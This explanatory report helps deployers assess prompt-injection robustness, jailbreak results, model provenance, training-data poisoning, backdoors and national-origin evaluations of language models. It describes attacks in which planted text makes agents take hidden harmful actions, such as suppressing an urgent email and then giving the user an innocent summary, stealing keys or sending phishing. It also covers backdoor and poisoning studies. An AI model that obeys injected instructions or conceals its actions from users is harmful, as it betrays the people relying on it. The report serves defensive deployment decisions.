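OpenAI's results show that a model's resistance to direct and indirect attacks can differ widely. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly through the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in tool results and other outside content. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the figures in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) imply failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, respectively. The direct and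 indirect tests use different attacks, so the ratio between their failure rates means little, but a deployer should ask which kind of attack a vendor's figure covers.

The mail agent is the most exposed to prompt injection, because anyone can write to it and it can take actions. The hospital's assistant reads scanned referrals, so an outsider could use one to distort a letter. The ministry's model can't send anything out, but a document submitted by a company or a foreign government could still slant a summary. Jailbreaks matter less in all three cases. An official could use one to get the model to reveal restricted text, but only if the software had already put that text into the context. A jailbreak score in a ranking is therefore weak evidence for choosing a model in any of these cases.

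### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan held with AI developers and the British and US governments' AI testing bodies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools such as mail or shopping, 15 involved program code, and eight had the agent use a screen, mouse and keyboard. Each gave the agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write part of something the agent would read. In one, a user asks the agent to check for urgent e-mail. The attacker controls a marketing message in the inbox and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful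 only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Most real attackers would find the task harder, because participants saw the conversation up to the point where their text appeared and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also average in beginners and abandoned experiments, and they mostly omit harmful actions that the agent disclosed. Disclosure helps only slightly if an office's invoices have already gone to a stranger. When disclosed actions are included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts,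 nearly twice its headline rate, while robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1–3%.

Stronger attacks also succeed much more often. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. On a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, single attempts worked on the same model 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That is nine times the rate in the competition.

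In the reruns, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who practises privately on a weak model therefore gains little against the most robust one, while a deployer with a weak model is exposed to attacks developed for almost any other. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, which had earlier found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US ones, helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to organisations choosing a model for an agent.

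More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31 and not statistically significant, though 13 models are too few to rule out a real link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, at 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than raw capability.

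### Coding agents and the software around them

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents that could run any command on an isolated computer. The benchmark combines 40 long tasks, such as fixing or installing software, with 56 attacks whose aims include stealing keys, corrupting data and creating administrator accounts. The researchers hid the attack instructions in places such as file names, documents and program output, and tested 19 models without defences in a total of 26,220 runs.

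On average, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. Rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano tied for the second-lowest rate, at 8.4%. Sonnet's rate is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. A separate check for traces such as stolen files or changed credentials put Sonnet at 11.4%.

Attacks can disrupt a model's work even when it rarely follows the planted instructions. Haiku 4.5 completed 75% of its tasks normally but only 52.6% under attack. GPT-5, by contrast, completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs but carried out the planted instruction in 26.3%, often treating it as just another step in the job. When the work is finished as requested, the user has little reason to check for harm such as a stolen key.

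Results also depended heavily on the agent software. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test program and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, keeping the model and task the same. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Chance probably explains part of this drop, since successful attacks in the competition also often failed when rerun on the same model. The share that still worked ranged from 9% to 36% across combinations of model and software, so a deployer can't correct benchmark scores by a fixed percentage.

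Nguyen and colleagues tested defences with five models on a harder set of tasks and attacks.

| Defence | Average attack success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58.2% |
| A separate filter model (Llama Guard or Qwen Guard) | About 44% |
| Rewording outside content before the agent reads it | About 42% |
| Labels around each piece of outside content | About 26% |
| Explicit instructions to resist injected commands | 14.3% |

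Explicit instructions are very easy to add, but their side effects varied by model. They raised task completion by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Rewording made attacks more successful on two of the five models.

The most useful recent comparison for a hospital or ministry that runs its own model is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The company tested 11 open-weight models, including its own Beam, in its own agent software. Across 949 attacked runs per model, the attack success rate ranged from zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. A short instruction to treat tool output as data cut the rate from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling, from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam.

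These low rates apply to a single attack that did not adapt to the model or the instruction. It comes from a benchmark that has been public since 2024, so some developers may have trained their models to resist it. Beam did less well when Gray Swan attacked it with an automated system that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but the system could still find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different agent software, probably without Reflection's protective instruction. Even so, a rate of zero against one known attack doesn't show that a model is immune.

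### Results for newer hosted models

Most models in the competition now have successors. According to Reflection AI, Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an October relaunch with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 compares recent models on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Schneier quotes the following chances of an attacker succeeding within 15 attempts.

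| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic chose to publish these figures, and its own models lead, but an outside company built the benchmark and the gap is too large to dismiss. Comparisons among closely related models are less reliable because the ranking can depend on the test. In OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, the order of its three GPT-5.6 models reverses, with Luna the most robust at 2.94%, then Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%.

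Developers' own figures are hard to compare because each company runs different tests. VentureBeat found that Anthropic used tests from Gray Swan and an internal browser test for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI used an internal test of connected services for GPT-5.5. Developers also keep publishing new cards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which has its own section on prompt injection. Deployers should look up the results for the exact version they plan to use, and check how many attempts the attacker had and which tools the agent had.

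### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

The calculation for the hospital's letters also applies to repeated attacks. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 39% at the competition's lowest rate (0.5%) and over 99.9% at its highest (8.5%). An attacker would have an even chance of success after about 138 attempts at the lower rate and eight at the higher. Here n counts only hostile e-mails, but sending a hundred of them costs an attacker almost nothing.

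Real attempts aren't independent. Several tests report success rates after one attempt and after many, so their results can be compared with the formula. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of its system card.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
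| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the breach rate in every row, and the gap can be large, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts a breach in 99.4% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The true figure is about 50%, because attacks never succeed in the other half, however many are made.

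Attacks may also be so similar that a model that resists one will resist the next. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times. This repetition can mislead developers as well as testers. In the research Zorz describes, training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The formula can also understate the risk. A capable attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. For several models it rose faster for a while, possibly because participants had found a strategy that worked and reused it. An average rate is also too low for a deployer whose agent is one of the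 vulnerable ones, who in the example above faces a rate of 10% rather than 5%. The formula therefore probably overstates the danger for a typical deployment but may understate it for an office targeted by a skilled attacker.

After one successful breach, the attacker can send the same message again, to the same office or to others that use the same model. A mail agent should therefore have a limit on how many messages it processes from one sender, and staff should review its logs for repeated attempts.

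### Choosing a robust model or limiting the agent

Some people would deal with prompt injection mainly by picking the most robust model. Others assume that any model will eventually fail, so they restrict what it can do.

Choosing a model that resists planted instructions has become much more attractive in the past year. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts is ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. Switching to such a model takes little engineering and doesn't restrict what the agent can do, whereas a mail agent that needs permission for everything saves no time. A robust model can also prevent harm that permissions don't cover, such as a summary slanted by planted instructions.

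Still, a model with no failures in 129 scenarios could have a failure rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real attacks. Anthropic's staff don't rely on the model alone. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, Cherny added that attack success drops to about zero when the model is combined with detectors for injected text and Claude Code's Auto Mode.

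Limits on an agent's abilities work whatever the attacker writes. If a mail agent has no tool for making payments, for example, no e-mail can make it pay. Dziemian and colleagues found that some attacks work on many models, so they recommend designs that restrict agents' abilities and keep untrusted text from determining what an agent does next.

In one such design, the agent lists the steps needed for its owner's request before it sees any outside text, and the software blocks any other step. Another design gives the stranger's e-mail to a second model that has no tools and can return only a fixed kind of answer, such as a date and time. The software checks that the answer is a date and time, then passes it to the main agent, which never sees the e-mail. The stranger can still propose an unsuitable meeting time but can't obtain the invoices. These designs suit routine requests but not a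 long complaint that needs a thoughtful reply, because the model writing the reply has to read the complaint.

For such cases, the deployer can restrict the tools instead. The mail agent could file messages freely, forward them only to addresses inside the office, and save replies to strangers as drafts. The surrounding software must enforce these rules, because an attacker can try to override a rule that exists only in the prompt. Reflection AI describes a trial in which Beam runs a vending business in the company's New York office. An outside firm, Andon Labs, enforces spending caps and requires human approval for bank transfers, using controls outside the model.

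Human approval is useful only if the person sees what the agent will do. Participants in the competition repeatedly got agents to take a harmful action and then present an innocent summary, so an approval screen should show the recipient and attachments recorded by the software, not the agent's description. Someone who has to approve 200 actions a day will soon approve them without looking, so the office should require approval only for a few actions, such as sending a file outside the office for the first time.

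Limiting an agent's actions doesn't guarantee that its text is accurate. In the hospital, a planted instruction could make the model leave an allergy out of a letter without using any tools. The record system could insert the allergy list directly, so that the model can't omit it. At the ministry, the software can link each statement in a summary to the original passage, and officials can read the key documents themselves before an important decision.

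The evidence favours prioritising limits on what an agent can do when even one failure would be unacceptable. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface attackers had broken it in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, and in 57.1% even with extra safeguards. This difference within one model suggests that tools and setting can matter as much as the choice of model. The competition didn't test the designs described here, so the case for them rests more on how they work than on measured success rates. For example, an agent can't make a payment if it has no access to the payment system.

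Once those limits are in place, the model's robustness determines how often the remaining harms occur. The mail agent still needs one of the most robust models available because it must read strangers' messages and write replies, and a misleading reply can do harm even if the agent can't attach a file. A hospital or ministry with no outgoing tools can accept a somewhat less robust open-weight model if people check the text against its sources.

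## Where a model comes from and what may be hidden in it

Restricting an agent's tools limits the harm a hostile e-mail can do, but the model may already have faults before any such e-mail arrives. To judge this risk, a deployer needs to know the model's provenance, the documented history of who trained it, on what data, from which earlier model, and who has changed it since. Developers publish little of this, especially about training data, so the deployer often relies on people it can't identify.

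### Planted and accidental behaviour

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Attackers can use it to plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears. A dishonest supplier can plant one more easily, by training it directly into the model's parameters.

Models also acquire triggers by accident. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that researchers at Peking University found a harmless phrase from mathematics that made DeepSeek's R1 model reason without stopping. Random garbled characters could do the same. The fault seems accidental, since no one would obviously gain from planting it.

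Whether a fault is accidental or deliberate affects how easily testing can find it, even though the output alone doesn't reveal intent and a wrong dose is equally dangerous either way. Accidental faults appear as often as their triggers occur in ordinary work, so tests on realistic cases tend to find the common ones. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that no tester will use, such as a reference number that will first appear on a ministry's documents next year.

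### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stayed roughly the same across the model sizes tested. Before this, it seemed likely that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each of these contained some normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt included the phrase.

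The backdoor did not work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, and almost anyone can publish that many web pages.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Poisoned fine-tuning data is the more practical danger for a hospital that trains a model on its own case files, because anyone who can write to those files could add a few hundred poisoned notes, and even a large archive would offer little protection.

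The study's largest model is small by current standards, and gibberish is simple to teach and easy to notice. Making a model omit allergies from certain letters might take far more poisoned documents. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

Later work suggests that such filters can miss a backdoor. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the goals of the benevolent Terminator from the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the murderous goals of the original character. The connection came from what the model had learned about the films before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data contained no harmful goals, so a filter for them would have removed nothing.

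A deployer can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models.

### Tampered files and what a signature proves

An attacker can compromise a model without access to its training data by changing the file a deployer downloads. Some older file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their descriptions, so opening it should not run any code. A deployer should insist on a format of this kind, but it doesn't protect against altered parameters.

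The company Mithril Security demonstrated such an alteration in 2023 with a model it called PoisonGPT. It edited an open-weight model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, leaving most other answers unchanged. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under a name one letter different from the real developer's, EleutherAI. On a standard benchmark, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points.

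Deployers can use three common checks on a model file.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash, a short number computed from the file | The file matches the one for which somebody published that number | Whether the published number is genuine |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly this file | Whether the signer is honest and the model sound |
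| Component list, or bill of materials | The supplier declares that it used these base models, data and software | Whether the list is true and complete |

If EleutherAI had signed its models, anyone who checked PoisonGPT against EleutherAI's real key would have found that it was a fake. A signature would not protect against the 250 poisoned web pages, because a developer who unknowingly trained on them would still sign the model. The signature should also cover the small files that come with the parameters. These usually include a template that arranges the instructions and messages before the model reads them, and an attacker who changes it can add a hidden instruction without altering the parameters.

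Component lists are most useful after someone has discovered a fault. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, a hospital with good lists can quickly find out which of its products contain that model. The ministry carries its model in on a physical medium, so it should compute the model's hash on the closed network and compare it with a value the developer provided separately.

### A derivative needs its own tests

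Many downloadable models are derived from earlier ones, for example by fine-tuning, compression or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers). Vendors often mention the well-known original, but its test results may not apply to the derivative.

Deniz and colleagues found an extreme example, in which a smaller model distilled from a reasoning model scored 2.6 out of 100 for adversarial robustness, compared with 56.9 for another model built on the same base. The tests require simple judgements, such as whether a review is positive, with the wording changed to mislead the model. Each question has only two or three possible answers, so random guessing would score far more than 2.6. The distilled model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

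Deniz and colleagues blame the smaller model's training, which used only text from the larger model and never corrected the smaller model's own answers. Its probabilities became concentrated on very few continuations, and small changes in the input could cause errors. Distillation that includes such corrections may do much less damage. The tests covered only misleading wording, so they don't show how the model would respond to jailbreaks or planted instructions.

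The model kept much of its apparent ability, so an ordinary benchmark might not have revealed the problem. A hospital that wants a small distilled model for a doctor's laptop should therefore test it on real referrals, with their abbreviations, misspellings and odd phrasing.

A derivative model can inherit unwanted traits even if the original's good test results no longer hold for it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference transferred when both models had the same base, so inspecting the training text may not be enough to rule out an inherited fault.

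### Tests of Chinese models

National origin is the most disputed part of provenance, largely because Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. The US testing centre CAISI published its first major evaluation of these models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the centre compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on local machines, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), so the results describe the models rather than DeepSeek's online service.

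Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents based on the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malicious software and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

Those DeepSeek models are now several versions old, and the gap has since narrowed for some Chinese models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, even though the testers picked the most effective of 31 attacks for each model, task and route. In a further test, limited to one malicious task and one route, an automated system developed new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed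 US models. NIST notes that Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August 2026.

In Reflection AI's test, the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted every attempt to make them follow planted instructions, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B failed about a third of the time when it had no protective instruction. The test covered only one known attack, but it shows that a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of how well it resists planted instructions.

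Resistance to jailbreaks has improved less consistently. In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own API. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 98–100% of the time (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, *Security Stress Test*, 2026). One was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, which still worked unchanged. FAR.AI reported no results for a US model in the same test, so the results show a serious weakness in this model but not how it compares with others. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in a test environment. Both results matter more to the potential victims of a hostile user than to a hospital whose doctors want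 to use a model to draft letters.

### Politics in the answers and in the code

A model's national origin shows most clearly in its answers to political questions. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This matters for a foreign ministry that summarises Chinese-language papers, though probably not for a hospital.

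Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported on programming tasks it had given to DeepSeek R1, again using downloaded parameters. Some requests included details about the customer that made no technical difference. Without such details, 19% of the programs had a severe vulnerability, but when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an unintended side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules on political content, and did not claim that anybody had planted the behaviour.

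R1 is now an old model, and 8 percentage points is a modest difference when nearly a fifth of the programs were already unsafe. But CrowdStrike's method is easy to repeat on any model. A ministry can give a model the same task several times, changing only the country or organisation it mentions, and compare the quality of the answers. This could reveal an accidental bias, though not a backdoor with a secret trigger.

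Models from elsewhere can have similar problems. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, put politically sensitive questions to models offered by European companies. When asked in Chinese, the French model Mistral Medium denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers. It never did so in French or English, but those samples were much smaller. This is one author's test and doesn't establish the cause. The model may have learned the denial from Chinese websites or from another model's output. A buyer who looked only at the developer's nationality would not have expected it.

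### Chinese and European tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, also tests Chinese models. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, it rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". The report also described a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack. These findings make it hard to dismiss all concern about Chinese models as foreign propaganda. But CAICT anonymised most of its detailed results, so a deployer can't use them to choose between models. It planned another round of tests for June and July 2026, with certificates and published results.

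Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, that the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre have begun testing Chinese open-weight models. The research centre uses its own secure computers and includes US and European models in the study. This design could make the comparison fairer, but an official said that safety and security were not the study's main focus. The Commission doesn't plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work. ENISA and the research centre are also building a platform where energy, finance and health organisations can try AI tools on mock networks. The platform is due by the end of 2026 and may be more useful to a hospital than a general ranking.

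### Are the US evaluations fair?

The US evaluations come from a government that wants its own companies to win. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". The centre is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks searching for backdoors in adversaries' systems and working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, called the DeepSeek evaluation a political attack and pointed out that it presented no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft.

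Hartford is right about the missing evidence, but the results don't depend on it. An agent that forwards login details to a stranger is dangerous even if its developer had good intentions. The evaluation found weak defences, and Lutnick turned that finding into a claim that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

A further, technical objection is that part of the gap in the security tests of GLM-5.2 could come from the safeguards around the models. The US models had their providers' additional safeguards switched on, while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI replies that these are the configurations people would get, since someone who downloads GLM-5.2 receives no such safeguards. This is a good answer for a deployer choosing between a hosted US model and a self-hosted Chinese one, but it doesn't help a deployer that would add its own filters.

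CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that a US model could match DeepSeek's best at lower cost, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. For that evaluation, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its settings. The measurements look sound, though CAISI's political mandate is a reason to read its methods carefully and perhaps to discount its press releases.

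### "We run it on our own servers, so its origin doesn't matter"

Engineers often defend a Chinese open-weight model, or one from an unknown developer, with an argument like this:

1. A developer can harm us only by obtaining our data or by controlling the service we use.
2. If we run the model on our own servers, the developer can do neither.
3. Therefore, the model's origin doesn't matter.

The second premise is largely true, as long as the software around the model makes no outside calls. This addresses a common and reasonable worry about using DeepSeek's own app or API.

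A developer also determines how the model behaves, so the first premise is false. CAISI and CrowdStrike both ran DeepSeek's parameters on machines that DeepSeek didn't control, and the weaknesses were still there. If a supplier had planted a backdoor, it would work just as well on the ministry's own servers.

The deployer also loses any filters and fixes that a provider would have supplied. The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that self-hosting removes the developer's access to the data. How much the remaining risk matters depends on the task. It matters little for a model that sorts canteen invoices for a clerk to check, and much more for one whose summaries influence a minister's decisions.

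### "We refuse all models from country X"

The opposite policy is also popular:

1. Models from country X are more likely to contain behaviour that could harm us.
2. We can tell which models come from X.
3. The models we would use instead are safer for our purposes.
4. Therefore, we should refuse all models from X.

The first premise has some support in China's case. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and China's rules for public AI services require their output to uphold "core socialist values". Tests have detected the political effects. None of the tests described here found a deliberate backdoor, but most weren't designed to find one, and all of them could have missed one with a well-chosen trigger. This possibility deserves more weight if the Chinese state has a reason to target the deployer. It is much more likely to care about a foreign ministry's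 summaries than about a clinic's letters.

Buyers often can't tell where a model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A hospital that bans Chinese models may therefore already have one inside its record software. The report also cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect outputs from US models and copy their abilities, so part of what a Chinese model learned may have come from American models.

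The third premise needs evidence about the actual alternatives. GPT-OSS-120B was much worse than Kimi K3 at resisting planted instructions, and Mistral Medium denied the Xinjiang camps. Poisoned web pages can also end up in any developer's training data. The ban also has a practical drawback, since the committee itself concludes that the US has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. A hospital might be less safe if it replaced a Chinese model on its own servers with a weaker one, or with a hosted service that stores its prompts.

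The strongest case for a ban is that testing can't rule out a secret trigger. If a hostile government could influence the developer and would gain from misleading the deployer, refusing the model is a sensible precaution even without proof of a backdoor. A ministry in that position has good reason to accept a somewhat weaker model. By the same reasoning, a European ministry should ask what US authorities could demand of a US developer, although it may reasonably judge an ally less likely to abuse that power.

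The House Homeland Security Committee also worries about dependence. Some new Chinese licences require certain big companies to first agree terms with the developer, and China's government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. American models also carry this kind of risk, and two of Anthropic's were withdrawn in June.

A deployer that adopts a ban, or must follow one by law, should also apply it to derivatives. Its contracts should require vendors to name every base model in a product and every model whose outputs they used for training, and to give notice before changing any of them. The hospital would benefit from the same clause even without a ban, because it can't repeat its tests after a change it doesn't know about.

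## Interpretability as a reason to prefer one model over another

Since no test can rule out a secret trigger, the ministry might prefer a model whose workings it can examine. Hospitals and banks get similar advice, on the grounds that nobody should rely on a decision they can't understand. People use "interpretable" to mean several things, so whether interpretability is a good reason to choose a model depends on which of them the deployer would get.

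### Four things people call interpretability

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model's internal workings produce its output. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, note that researchers traditionally associate the word with models simple enough to understand directly, such as small decision trees. Large language models are too complex to understand directly, so researchers need special methods to study their parameters and internal activity.

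An explanation after the fact comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. It might highlight the input words that most affected an answer, or justify the answer in prose. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect what the model computed, from plausible ones, which make sense to the reader, and useful ones, which help the reader achieve a goal. If a model omits an allergy from a draft and then writes that the record marks it as resolved, a clinician may find the explanation plausible even though that note in the record had no effect on the draft.

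Transparency about training means the developer discloses how it made the model, ideally including the data. The OLMo models, for example, come with their training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool called OLMoTrace searches such data for passages that match an output word for word. A match shows where the model could have seen the text, but not why the model produced it.

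Finally, anyone can read a reasoning model's written reasoning without special tools, which makes it attractive to deployers.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Model published with its training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study of internal workings | Only by the provider and outsiders it admits | Possible with specialist staff | Possible with specialist staff |
| Explanation after the fact | Mostly methods that change the input and compare outputs | Also methods that use the parameters and internal activity | As for any open-weight model |
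| Transparency about training | Whatever the developer discloses | Whatever the developer discloses | The deployer can search the data |
| Readable reasoning text | Often a summary, or nothing | In full, if the model writes any | In full, if the model writes any |

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need access to a model's parameters and internal activity. Outsiders usually can't apply these methods to the most powerful models, even though worries about those models motivate much of the research. Even with an open-weight model, the methods require specialised software and a good understanding of neural networks, which few hospitals have in-house.

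### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for choosing models by interpretability. It mainly concerns models that make predictions, such as whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. In outline, it runs:

1. People must be able to check the reasons behind a high-stakes decision.
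2. Explanations added to an opaque model are not faithful to what it computes.
3. There is usually an interpretable model that is about equally accurate.
4. Therefore, people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict new arrests. Its formula is secret and uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate, and a defendant's lawyer could check its prediction in a minute. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

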